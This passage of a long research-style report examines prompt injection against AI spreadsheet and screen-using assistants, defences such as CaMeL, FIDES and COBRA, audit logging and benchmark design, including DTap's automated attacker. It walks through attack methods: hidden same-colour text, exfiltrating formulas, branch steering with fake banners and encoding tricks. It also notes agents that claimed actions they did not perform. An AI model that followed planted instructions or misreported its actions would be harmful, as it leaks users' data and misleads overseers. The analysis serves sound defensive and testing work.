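Hiding untrusted data in variables helps. When both agents used checks, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic agent in every setting except travel. By these figures, the loss compared with an unprotected agent is still large, with the average over the four settings falling from 84% to 50%, although Costa and colleagues describe it as modest. A better model recovers part of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

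Many of the remaining failures are intentional. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks forbid. About 44% of the banking tasks depend on untrusted content in this way, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks.

The zeros also don't cover every kind of attack. Costa and colleagues left out, among other cases, attacks that changed the text of a result without changing the agent's actions or leaking data. Inserting a false growth figure into the analyst's comparison would be one such attack.

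### Labels on the analyst's workbook

Suppose the assistant labels her prompt and the "Model" sheet as trusted, and the "Benchmarks" sheet and the screenshot as untrusted. Every value it reads from the screenshot is untrusted, even if it's correct, because the software can't determine which parts of the picture a stranger may have changed. The policy allows untrusted data in the body of a message, as FIDES can, but doesn't let that data influence the choice of action or recipient.

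| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Compare our growth with the table in the picture" | Works | Only she sees the answer |
| "Copy the picture's figures into a new column" | Works | The cells hold plain values and keep the untrusted label |
| "Email the comparison to my manager" | Works | She chose the recipient, who may read the forecast |
| "Email it to the address in the picture" | Stops | A stranger may have chosen the recipient |
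| "Draw it with an online chart service" | Stops | The service may not read the forecast |
| "Follow the steps in the imported sheet" | Stops | Untrusted text would determine the actions |

The first row holds only if the chat window doesn't load outside images, because otherwise the answer itself could leak the forecast. The defence in the last row would have stopped the attack on ChatGPT for Google Sheets, but it would also have blocked any legitimate workflow that a supplier had written into a sheet.

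A conditional request falls in between. If she types "Email my manager if industry growth is above 10%", the assistant needs only a yes or no from the screenshot. A policy could allow this, but whoever changed 4% to 14% would then decide whether the email goes out.

The comparison in the first row would still contain the false 14%. Labels can let the assistant mark the figure as coming from the screenshot, but they can't correct it. If she checks the figure with its publisher and types it herself, it gets the same trusted label as the rest of her prompt.

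### Keeping the label through text recognition and summaries

Text recognition turns the picture of "14%" into three ordinary characters. If the software pastes them into a prompt without their label, the next program cannot distinguish them from the analyst's own words. A summary is even riskier because it can reword a planted instruction. Each conversion step therefore has to copy the label from its input to its output, including when one model summarises a workbook before the main model reads it.

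Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that an attack can succeed when a label gets lost. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent had the data summarised without letting its planner see it, then put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

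On a larger benchmark with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL. The leak was rare in that test, but an attacker who knows about it can target it. Peters-Gill and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.0% by sending instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. The system then completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

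A model can't reliably keep such a label internally. Attention mixes information from the text and the image in the same vectors, as the LLaVA experiments showed, so a strict system would have to label those vectors, and almost everything the model computed afterwards, "untrusted". Developers can mark the untrusted part of the input, as SecAlign does, but the network only learns to use the mark as a clue, and nothing enforces it.

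Costa and colleagues therefore track labels outside the model and give its output the combined label of everything it read. This is safe but often too strict, since one untrusted email in a long conversation would cause an answer to be labelled untrusted even if the answer doesn't use it. They mention a looser method that identifies which inputs influenced an answer and generates the answer again from those alone.

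### Agents that work from a screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate programs by clicking on the screen. Without seeing the screen, the planner writes out every branch in advance, such as what to do if a cookie banner appears. An isolated vision model then reports what is on the screen and where to click. Plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo.

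Under this protection, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 28% of 109 tasks on the first attempt and 57% when it had five attempts. It appears to have solved these tasks without protection, so most users would notice the loss. The protection added 1.88 times the unprotected agent's token use. A version based on FIDES, which calls the planner again at every step, added 29.6 times the unprotected agent's use.

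Isolating the planner still leaves one kind of attack possible, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They made an advertisement look like a cookie banner, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. The attack gave the vision model a false target for an action already in the plan, closing a cookie banner. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code, or with a second model's reading, didn't reliably stop such attacks.

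*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a defence called COBRA. The same click can have different effects, so COBRA checks the resulting web request or tool call against the destinations, operations and values permitted for that branch of the plan. None of the 199 attacks in the paper's own benchmark succeeded against COBRA. On the 74 that other agents could also run, the attack success rate was 94.4% for an ordinary agent and 89.5% for one with only an isolated planner. The benchmark counts an attack as successful if it breaks COBRA's own constraints, so COBRA's result mainly confirms that it enforces them.

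Tests on other teams' benchmarks are more informative. In one, COBRA restricted the agent to approved websites, but 14 of 19 attacks still worked because they misused another function of an approved site. When COBRA also had a list of each site's operations, it blocked all 19. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that few websites may want to publish such lists.

COBRA reduced task completion most on spreadsheets. With Claude Sonnet 5 and up to five attempts per task, an ordinary agent completed 35 of 47 tasks in LibreOffice Calc, while COBRA completed 14. Over all 361 tasks, the completion rate fell from 51.0% with the ordinary agent to 38.8% with COBRA. Advance planning doesn't always reduce completion, though. In the code editor VS Code, COBRA completed 18 of 23 tasks, compared with 14 for the ordinary agent.

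COBRA also can't verify every value on a screen. If a shop's checkout request contains only item numbers, the agent has to read the price from the page, where an advertisement may show a similar-looking price. The analyst's 14% has the same problem, because no outgoing request contains a figure to check it against.

### Narrower limits for a workbook

A spreadsheet assistant can use simpler limits than tracking labels everywhere. The most direct is to block any formula it writes that contacts an outside server. The software has to check the formula's function and destination, because searching outgoing text for private data is unreliable. Rahman and Kim tried such a search, and GPT-4o still leaked the token in 60% of attempts when the page included an instruction to encode it. They then extended the filter to decode several encodings, but it missed every leak in one encoding they had left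 out.

A list of permitted destinations has no such gap, since it applies whatever the content is. However, formulas that fetch live share prices would stop working until someone approved the provider. The list also gives no protection if an attacker can read what arrives at an approved site. Scripts and clickable links need the same limit, or data can leave through them.

The analyst could also keep the imported benchmarks in a separate workbook, have the assistant clean them up there without access to the forecast, and copy only the numbers she needs into her own file. Rahman and Kim separate the planner from the reader on the same principle, and their agent still completed nine of ten harmless tasks. But separate files help only if the assistant can't open the forecast while working on the benchmarks. The ChatGPT add-on followed links from workbook to workbook, and Copilot searched the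 user's mailbox. Copying numbers by hand also takes time and doesn't correct false ones.

For actions that remain possible, the approval window needs to show the full formula or message, which it did not do in CellShock, and the approval should cover only that exact action. COBRA stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each website or tool description that a user approves, and requires a new approval if the description changes. An assistant could do the same with an approved formula, so that it couldn't swap in a different web address afterwards.

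Labels could also reduce how often the assistant asks for confirmation, which would reduce the confirmation fatigue that Costa and colleagues warn about. Of the six requests in the analyst's table, the assistant would need to interrupt her only for the three that are stopped.

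## What would an audit of such a system have to record and check?

Suppose the analyst's forecast turns up at a competitor. Her firm would want to know whether the assistant leaked it, which input caused the leak and whether it could happen again. PromptArmor could answer these questions about CellShock because it had set up the attack and could read the receiving server's log. The firm would not have access to such a log, so it would need its own records. Natanzi and Tang list this kind of accountability as a security objective for language model systems, alongside confidentiality and integrity.

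### The evidence, in order

The table lists the records an auditor needs, with entries that the analyst's comparison might produce.

| Record | Entry for the analyst's comparison | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and conversion steps | A typed prompt, two sheets turned into comma-separated text, and a screenshot shrunk from 1920 × 1080 to 1456 × 819 pixels | Whether content reached the model by a route that no filter covers |
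| Exact pixels and text received | The shrunken screenshot and the full text of both sheets | Whether the input held anything she couldn't see |
| Origin of each fragment | Prompt: the analyst. "Model": her firm. "Benchmarks": a supplier's website. Screenshot: unknown | Who could have written the 14% |
| Target of each reference | "Our growth": cell D12 on "Model". "The table in the picture": the upper of two tables | Whether the assistant compared the right figures |
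| Actions and outbound requests | One answer displayed, no cells changed, no outside server contacted | Whether any data left |

The audit's inventory has to include everything the assistant can fetch on its own, such as linked workbooks and the user's mailbox. It also has to include the version and settings of each conversion program, because an auditor who resizes a file with a different program, version or settings may not find a sentence that appeared in the model's input.

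The log must include the screenshot as it was after the last conversion, saved in a lossless format. JPEG compression could destroy evidence, since it weakened the optimised pictures that Zhang and colleagues tested. If another model summarised the workbook first, the log must also include that summary, because a second run might word it differently.

A provenance label has to stay with cells when someone copies them. Excel had no such label to check in CellShock. The screenshot's label can be "unknown", as long as the software then treats the screenshot as untrusted.

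The target is easy to log when the assistant writes code, because the code specifies the range. When the model answers directly, there is no code to take the range from. The assistant could name the cell before answering, but its answer need not depend on that cell. Software can enforce the choice by passing only that cell to the step that calculates the comparison.

The log has to cover the actions of the programs around the assistant as well as its own. In CellShock, Claude only wrote a formula, and Excel sent the request, so a log of Claude's actions alone would show the edit but not the transmission. The log should also keep the exact text of each approval window, or an auditor can't tell what the user agreed to.

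### Finding out which input mattered

Complete records could show that the model received 4% from a cell and 14% from the screenshot, and that it answered 14%, but not why it gave that answer. If asked, the model may give an explanation that doesn't describe how it produced the answer. It might name the screenshot because 14% appears there, even if the answer came from a hidden row with the same figure. A planted instruction that affected the answer could also affect the explanation. An auditor can use the explanation to decide what to test, but not as proof of which input the model used.

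Stronger evidence comes from paired tests, in which the auditor runs the same request with one difference and compares the results. Suppose the assistant sometimes tries to send data to an unknown server, and the auditor suspects that a sentence on the "Benchmarks" sheet is the cause. She makes a copy of the workbook with fake figures and replaces the sending function with one that only records attempts. The table gives invented results for 30 runs of each version.

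| Version | Runs with an attempt to send data | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 | This is the baseline |
| Screenshot removed | 17 | The screenshot probably matters little |
| "Benchmarks" removed | 0 | The attempts depend on something in that sheet |
| Sentence replaced with a harmless one of the same length | 0 | The content of the sentence matters |
| Sentence moved from the cell to the screenshot | 5 | The model follows it less often in a picture |
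| Sentence moved from the cell to the prompt | 28 | The model usually complies when the user asks |

The audit needs the harmless replacement as a control because it keeps the task the same. Removing the whole sheet also removes the data the user asked about, so the assistant may have stopped only because it had nothing to compare.

Moving the sentence to the prompt shows whether the model would carry out the request at all. If it refused there too, a low compliance rate when the sentence is in a cell would not show that the model distinguishes the user's words from a stranger's. Moving the sentence to the screenshot is harder to interpret, because the words may also become less legible or come later in the input sequence. The auditor should keep the input order fixed and check that the model can transcribe the words.

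She could also plant a harmless instruction, such as one to end the answer with a particular word. If the model follows it, text in that place can steer the model, but if it doesn't, a better disguised instruction might still work, as Rahman and Kim's tests showed.

The difference between 18 and 17 could easily be due to chance. Zero attempts in 30 runs is a clear drop from 18, but the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

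Removing one input at a time can mislead when two inputs work together. If the same instruction is in the sheet and the screenshot, removing either may change nothing. The auditor then has to test all four combinations and calculate

interaction = p(both) − p(sheet only) − p(screenshot only) + p(neither)

where each *p* is the rate of attempts when the hostile content is in those places. If the rates are 60%, 30%, 0% and 0%, the interaction is 30 percentage points. The screenshot does nothing alone but doubles the rate when the sheet also carries the instruction. CrossInject's altered images had a similar effect.

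### Three levels of access

How much of this an auditor can do depends on what she can see.

| Access | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| An outside customer sees inputs and outputs | Whether changing an input changes the answer | What the model received after conversion, or whether a request left unnoticed |
| A vendor has full logs | What the model received, what the assistant did and what left | Which input caused the behaviour, unless the vendor also runs paired tests |
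| An auditor has the logs and the model's weights | Which connections inside the network the answer depended on | Who wrote the content, if the logs don't record it |

The customer can run most of the paired tests, but she can't always explain the results. If the model doesn't follow an instruction in her picture, it may have read the instruction without acting on it, or the service may have shrunk the picture until the words were illegible. Her firm's network log can help when Excel sends the request from her computer, but if the connection was encrypted, the log may contain only the server's name, not the full address with the private text in it.

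The vendor's logs can answer both questions if they are complete. They may be incomplete if the vendor uses another company's model, because that company could convert the image again. The vendor may also be the party under investigation. Natanzi and Tang include logs in what a system must protect from tampering, and they treat an insider with access to the logs as a possible attacker. They recommend separating duties, so the person who runs the assistant should not be able to edit its audit log.

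An auditor with access to the model's weights can also use attention knockout, which blocks chosen attention connections inside the network. She could stop later positions from attending to the suspect sentence without removing it from the input. If the probability of the hostile formula fell from 60% to 5%, the formula would depend on information from those connections. If the probability barely changed, the information might have taken another route, for example through neighbouring cells whose representations already contained it.

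The same cut can disrupt a model's ordinary work, so she would have to repeat it with a harmless sentence in the same place. She would also need the logged input, because she couldn't tell from the weights alone what the model received that day. The knockout studies described earlier don't show that the method would give clear results for an agent that reads a workbook and writes formulas.

### Which records would have exposed the Claude for Excel leak?

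Several records could have exposed the leak before any data left the workbook. Others would have helped only afterwards.

| Moment | Record | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Before the leak, on import | Font and background colours of the copied cells | Text in the same blue as its background |
| Before the leak, when Claude read the sheets | The full text received, with its origin | An outside source describing a drawing tool that the user had never mentioned |
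| Before the leak, at the approval | The complete formula | A web address containing a summary of the financial model |
| After the leak | The outbound request | The server contacted and the text sent |
| After the leak | The history of every edit | The formula, even in runs where Claude later replaced it with a chart |

The early records would have prevented the leak only if a person or program had checked them before Excel sent the request. Excel sends the request at once, so a review of the log the next morning would have been too late. The colours and the formula are best suited to automatic checks, because ordinary software can compare two colours or find an address in a formula. The text about the drawing tool is harder to judge because it looked like routine documentation.

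The finished workbook could mislead an investigator, since Claude might have already removed the formula. The hidden text might still be on the second sheet, but it would prove only that someone had planted an instruction. To establish which figures were sent out, the firm would need the outbound request, or at least the formula and evidence that Excel had loaded it.

### Inspecting a workbook without running it

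Some of these checks need no model at all. Static inspection means examining a file's contents without running its code or asking an assistant to act on it. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, provide a useful checklist. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, asks agents to build financial workbooks from scratch. It has 129 grading criteria, of which between 105 and 126 apply to any one task. One category, "Potential Dangers", covers:

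- hidden sheets, unless the author discloses and justifies them;
- hidden rows and columns, except those collapsed within a grouping;
- text that formatting conceals, such as white letters on white or a number format that makes a filled cell look blank;
- links to other workbooks, unless the task requires them;
- macros, which the author has to disclose and justify.

The criteria are meant for finished work, but a firm could adapt them to check the files it receives. CellShock used blue text on blue, so the check should compare each cell's font color with its background instead of searching for white text. The rule on links covers links to other workbooks, but the leak went to a website. Another criterion discourages WEBSERVICE, a function that fetches web content, but only because it is uncommon. A security check should flag every function that can contact an outside server.

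MBABench-2.0 checks 20 of its criteria with fixed rules and leaves 109 to a judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol. Poeltl and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on 12 workbooks. In 1,152 verdicts, it missed 11.1% of the violations that the experts found and wrongly reported a violation in 1.82% of cases where there was none. On examples built to test single criteria, it missed 3.4% of violations.

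An 11.1% miss rate is too high for a security check. If a workbook had five hidden passages and the judge missed each independently at that rate, the chance of missing at least one would be 1 − 0.889⁵, or 44%. The rate is an average over many criteria, most of them unrelated to hidden text, so the rate for hidden text could be lower. It could also be higher, since an attacker would try to evade the judge. Fixed rules are better where they suffice. For example, a workbook file records which sheets are hidden, and a simple program can read that record every time.

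Static inspection would still miss a false growth figure, and a check limited to cells would miss text inside an embedded picture. Static inspection would also flag many harmless files, because people often hide rows to tidy a worksheet.

A finished workbook cannot replace the origin records either. Poeltl and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's Excel add-ins often left out notes on formulas and the sources of assumptions. The add-ins did worse on this than the same models in the companies' own apps. An auditor who opened such a workbook might find the 14% without a source.

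### What standards and laws require

The best-known guidance is a list of the ten main risks for language model applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free advice on software security. OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August, with prompt injection first. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), the entry covers instructions in images, audio and retrieved content, including input that people can't read or that the interface doesn't display. The previous edition's entry, copied in *OWASP LLM01*, already covered instructions hidden in images, although Respan describes cross-modal attacks as an addition. In that edition, OWASP also called for more research on defences for multimodal models.

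Other entries in the new list are also relevant to an audit. Respan reports that the entry on sensitive information treats tool-call arguments, logs and telemetry as places where data can leak. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that the entry on output handling now covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output. Excel did this in CellShock.

OWASP also drew on a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents. Prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten on incident count alone, but a practitioner vote carried three quarters of the weight and kept it first. The project's leaders attribute the low count to strong defences. Poor records could be another reason, because a firm that can't trace a leak to a hidden instruction can't report it as prompt injection.

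Auditors can describe their findings using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP mapped its risks to nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS. An auditor can use this mapping to give a finding an identifier that other firms recognise. But ATLAS is a reference work and does not require anyone to save an image or label a cell.

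OWASP's list has no legal force either, though Respan says auditors and corporate buyers treat it as a baseline. The main binding rule is in the EU's AI Act. Article 15 will require high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and Zerohunt's *Prompt injection OWASP LLM01* takes this to include resistance to prompt injection. That reading is reasonable because the article mentions inputs designed to make a model err, but the article sets no separate test for images or documents. Article 12 will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, but not to save every pixel and cell. Whether these duties apply depends on what a system is for. Software that screens job applicants can count as high-risk, while a tool that compares growth rates probably does not.

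Since no rule fixes the scope of such an audit, the audit report has to state it. Respan, which sells security tests, advises testers to record which edition of the OWASP list they used, sort tests by the access each one requires, and report anything they couldn't test as untested. A customer who audits the system might therefore report that she found no leak in 50 conversations but could not inspect the conversion steps or the outbound requests.

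### Logs that hold secrets

A log full enough to help the analyst's firm investigate a leak could itself be leaked, and it would contain her forecast, the screenshot and any emails the assistant had read together. Natanzi and Tang point out that logs and telemetry need their own safeguards against leaks, because a defence elsewhere in the system doesn't protect them. Removing private data from the log reduces the danger but also removes evidence. If the software deletes the figures from a logged outbound address, an investigator can't tell whether the address contained the forecast.

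One partial solution is to store a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The firm can then confirm that a file it still holds is the one the model received, without keeping a second copy. An ordinary hash doesn't keep short values secret, though. Someone who obtained the hash of a growth rate could hash all 1,001 rates from 0.0% to 100.0% and find the match. A hash made with a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Neither kind reveals what the model received if the original file is gone.

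Storing the images also takes space. The analyst's shrunken screenshot needs 1456 × 819 × 3 bytes, or about 3.6 megabytes, before compression. An agent that loads 300 such images in an hour would produce about 1.1 gigabytes. Lossless compression would reduce that total without changing any pixels.

A reasonable compromise is to keep origins, targets and destinations for a long time. The full contents would be encrypted and deleted after a few weeks unless an alert leads to an investigation. This would protect most private data, but in a slow attack the original input might be deleted before the agent acts on it.

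The log also contains any hostile instruction word for word. If the firm uses a language model to search the log for attacks, that model receives the instruction too, so it should have no tools and no means of sending data out.

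## Why are these systems hard to test?

An audit can show what happened to one workbook. To judge an assistant before anything leaks, the analyst's firm would have to test it on inputs nobody has sent yet, and the number of possible inputs grows very quickly.

### Counting the cases

A tester could describe each case by five choices.

| Choice | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 3 | Image, spreadsheet cell, text file |
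| Way of hiding the content | 5 | Faint letters, altered font, hidden comment |
| Reference type | 6 | "This", a numbered step, a cell address |
| Operation | 8 | Summarise, compare, draw, email |
| Task | 20 | Compare growth with a benchmark, screen a CV |

This gives 3 × 5 × 6 × 8 × 20 = 14,400 cases, before the tester varies the wording. Some can't occur (a picture has no hidden columns, for example). A model may also respond differently each time it gets the same input, so one run per case isn't enough. With 30 runs per case, the test would take up to 432,000 runs.

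A common shortcut is pairwise testing, in which every two options appear together in at least one case. This takes at least 8 × 20 = 160 cases, because each operation must be tested with each task. It works well if failures depend on one or two choices.

An assistant might, however, leak data only when faint text in a picture coincides with a question about "the highlighted part". That failure depends on the carrier, the hiding method and the reference type, which have 90 possible combinations. Pairwise testing may not include the combination that causes the leak, and 160 cases picked at random would miss it about 17% of the time. Covering every combination of any three choices requires at least 6 × 8 × 20 = 960 cases. If the failure also depends on the operation and the task, 160 random cases have only about a 1% chance of including the combination that triggers it.

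The count of 14,400 also assumes that only one carrier holds hostile content. Li and colleagues describe attacks whose parts are harmful only in combination. In one such attack from 2022, the attacker trained a model to misbehave only when a trigger in the image and another in the text appeared together. A tester who checked one carrier at a time would never see the misbehavior. If each of the three carriers can be clean or hold content hidden in one of five ways, there are 6³ − 1 = 215 hostile arrangements instead of 15. The total then rises to 206,400 cases.

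Li and colleagues conclude that people can't explore this space systematically by hand, and they propose automated attackers. A firm can also focus its testing on the risks that matter most to it. The analyst's firm cares most about leaks, so it could test every operation that can send data out and sample the rest.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the firm runs 150 trials and no attack succeeds. If each trial independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

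p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 2%

An assistant that fails 2% of the time would therefore still pass such a test about one time in 20. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials. The firm needs about 300 clean trials to lower the bound to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

Even a low success rate matters if an attacker can try repeatedly. With a 1% chance per independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. The real figure may be lower, because attempts on the same assistant are rarely independent, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 showed. But an attacker can also send the same workbook to 100 firms, whose users will ask different questions about it.

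The bound of 2% also depends on how the firm chose its trials. Suppose the 150 trials were 15 repeats of ten attacks, and each attack either always works or always fails. The repeats then add no information, so the firm has only ten observations. With no successes in ten, the bound is 26%.

### How DTap builds and scores its attacks

Broad test coverage takes a lot of work. One of the largest tests of this kind, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack, PayPal and Google Sheets. In the simulated Google Sheets, an agent can read and change cells, write formulas, add comments and share a spreadsheet by email or link. A test attack could make the agent share a confidential workbook with a stranger without exposing anyone's real data. The software can return each service to a saved state, so every agent starts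 from the same mailbox or worksheet.

The benchmark has 6,682 tasks in 14 fields, such as finance, travel and customer management. Of these, 2,806 are harmless tasks that measure whether an agent is any use. Another 1,998 test indirect prompt injection, and in the remaining 1,878 the user is the attacker. The team produced the attacks as follows:

1. Researchers wrote a malicious goal and a judge, which is a program that checks whether an agent has achieved the goal.
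2. An automated attacker called DTap-Red chose from more than 200 strategies and decided where to place the hostile content. It could use tool descriptions, skill files and data such as emails, and also the prompt if the user was the attacker.
3. It tried the attack on an agent that ran GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit that connects a model to its tools.
4. If the attack failed, a second judge reported whether the agent had missed the hostile content or rejected it. DTap-Red then revised the attack, for up to ten rounds.
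5. The researchers selected attacks that had worked and ran them unchanged on eight other agents.

The project took about 16,000 hours of specialists' time and $120,000 in model fees. The time averages roughly 2.4 hours per task, including building the platform. At that rate, the 14,400 cases would take about 34,500 hours, though many could share material.

The table gives the percentage of harmless tasks each agent completed and the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

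| Toolkit and model | Harmless tasks (%) | Indirect attacks (%) | Attacks by the user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 86.3 | 17.7 | 28.9 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.8 | 25.2 | 26.9 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 36.2 | 28.5 | 46.5 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 35.6 | 38.6 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | 40.0 | 51.0 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.3 | 41.7 | 59.6 |
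| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 46.7 | 58.8 |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 87.0 | 55.7 | 47.9 |

Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust agent under both kinds of attack, but in their results OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 resisted indirect attacks better. Newer models have replaced most of the models tested, so the comparisons between conditions are now more useful than the rates.

Indirect attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time when it ran in OpenAI's toolkit and 35.6% when it ran in OpenClaw, where it completed nearly as many harmless tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenClaw's safer design, but the attacks may also suit OpenAI's toolkit better, because DTap-Red tuned them on an agent that used it. To separate the two explanations, the team would have to tune a second set of attacks on OpenClaw and compare the results.

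Success rates also depended on where the attacker put the hostile content. Against GPT-5.4, 83.3% of attacks through a skill file succeeded, compared with 22.2% of attacks through data from the simulated services, such as emails and documents. The analyst's case is closer to the second kind, since her benchmarks are data. The published rates for skill files are consistent with a sample of only 18 attacks, so the 83.3% is imprecise, although the gap is large.

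### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Chen and colleagues used the same fixed attacks on every agent, which makes the agents easier to compare. But a real attacker whose first workbook fails can change it and send another. In their own data on the customer-management tasks, DTap-Red succeeded about 37% of the time in its first round, more than 85% within three rounds and almost always within ten. These figures may leave out goals that DTap-Red never achieved, because the benchmark keeps only attacks that worked.

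The eight agents in the table faced attacks revised against a different agent, so Claude Code's 25.2% attack success rate is likely lower than an attacker would achieve by revising each attack against Claude Code itself. But the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked once, so a careless attacker would probably do worse than 25.2%. A fixed set of attacks measures how well those attacks transfer between agents, which may differ greatly from the risk that a given firm faces.

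The same problem affects tests of defences. A filter can block every attack in a published set because its developers had access to that set. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger, adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Li and colleagues still complained in 2026 that researchers evaluate many defences without an adaptive attacker.

A fairer test limits the attacker to, say, ten revisions or a day's work, and reports the success rate at each stage. The tester also has to say what the attacker learns after a failure. DTap-Red gets feedback from judges that can inspect the simulated service's internal state, but a stranger who emails a workbook to the analyst may learn nothing unless the data reaches them.

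### Reached, followed, harmed

An attack success rate often combines three outcomes that call for different fixes.

| Outcome | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The content reached the model | The converted input contains it, and the model can read it |
| The model followed it | The model produced the requested formula, tool call or sentence |
| Harm resulted | Data arrived at an outside server, or money left an account |

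The overall rate is a product:

p(harm) = p(reached) × p(followed, if reached) × p(harm, if followed)

Suppose two assistants each leak data in 5% of trials, and every followed instruction causes a leak. The first reads the hostile text in every picture and follows it 5% of the time. The second can read the text in only 10% of the pictures, but follows it half the time when it can. The two look equally safe, although the second is much worse at resisting instructions. If an update lets the second assistant read the text in every picture, it will leak data in 50% of trials.

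DTap's results include a similar case. On customer-management tasks, indirect attacks succeeded against the agent with GPT-OSS-120B only 9.3% of the time, compared with 66.4% for GPT-5.2 in the same toolkit. But the GPT-OSS-120B agent also completed only 4.2% of the harmless tasks, while GPT-5.2 completed 72.7%. Most attacks take several steps, so an agent that can't finish ordinary work will often fail to finish an attack. Chen and colleagues rightly describe the GPT-OSS-120B agent as neither secure nor capable.

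An attack that puts hostile text in a picture may fail only because the model can't read the text. The tester can check by asking the model to transcribe it in a separate run. If the model can't, the failed attack is no evidence of resistance. The tester should report the success rate for legible pictures separately, and also how often the pictures were illegible, since illegibility protects users only until the model gets better at reading images.

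An image attack may also fail because the agent never opens the image. In DTap's macOS tests of GPT-5.2, indirect attacks succeeded 30% of the time with text, 38% with text and an image, and 2% with an image alone. These percentages fit a sample of 50, so adding an image to the text produced about four more successes, and the image alone produced one. The low rate for images alone could mean that the agent resisted them, misread them or worked through text commands without looking at them. The combined rate suggests that images can strengthen an attack, as they did in CrossInject, but four successes are weak evidence. The Windows tests showed a similar pattern (28%, 35% and 1%), but the 35% appears as 13% elsewhere in the paper, so the Windows figures are unreliable.

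DTap's judges mainly check for the third outcome. In one task, a forged email thread makes it look as if the user has already agreed to pay an outsider. The judge checks the simulated PayPal account and counts the attack as a success only if the payment is complete and has the right recipient and amount. A pending payment counts as a failed attack, even though the agent acted on the forged thread. In the Windows tests, stolen data has to reach a simulated outside destination, and a copy saved on the same computer doesn't count. These are good measures of harm, but they understate how often agents obey malicious instructions.

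A test that reads only the agent's final answer can record a successful defence after data has already leaked. Chen and colleagues often saw agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits carry out a harmful action and then refuse the request. They suspect that these toolkits issue several tool calls at once, which leaves the model little chance to consider the result of each.

The opposite error is also possible. A model may claim to have sent an email when the tool call failed, and a grader who relies on the text would count harm that never happened. A tester who records all three outcomes for each trial can catch both errors.

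### A picture, a worksheet and a question in one task

The analyst's request depends on a screenshot, two worksheets and a typed prompt. A benchmark for her assistant would need tasks that require all of them, with hostile content in one or more. Otherwise the assistant could ignore the screenshot and still score well.

The survey by Jain and colleagues showed that research has concentrated on images and video. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) treats instructions in web pages, emails, PDFs and database records as one kind of injection, and instructions in images or audio as another. This is a sensible way to sort attacks, but a workbook with an embedded picture can carry both kinds, and testing either kind alone would miss how they interact.

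DTap has most of the necessary parts. Its Windows attacks can use hidden Excel sheets as well as images and text, and its agents can work from screenshots. But its main results group tasks by field and by where the attacker placed the content, so they don't show whether an instruction is more dangerous in a cell than in a picture. Its description of Google Sheets also doesn't mention formulas that load outside content, and data left the workbook through such formulas in CellShock.

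*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, tests agents that work through a computer's command line. It labels each injection with the channel it came through, so a tester can see where and how often an agent's defences fail. The same labels would be useful for the analyst's assistant, but that assistant is an office add-in and receives its inputs differently from a command-line agent.

It is unclear whether any public benchmark combines images, spreadsheets and text in a single task. A firm could build a small one by applying the paired tests from an audit to its own typical requests. Twenty requests would be too few to estimate a rate precisely, but they could reveal a route nobody had thought to block.

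### Tests that go out of date

A result for a closed product applies to the version tested. Claude for Excel, for example, changed within six days of PromptArmor's first test. Vendors can change a standing instruction, a filter or the way they resize images without announcing it or renaming the product. DTap can reset its simulated mailbox exactly, but it can't reset a model that runs on a vendor's servers.

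A firm can repeat a fixed set of test cases every week and watch for changes, but chance makes small changes hard to interpret. Suppose six of 150 attacks succeed in one week and one of 150 in the next. If nothing about the product had changed, a difference at least this large would still occur about 12% of the time. The firm would need more trials before it could attribute the drop to an update. It should also record the date and the model version, if the vendor states it.

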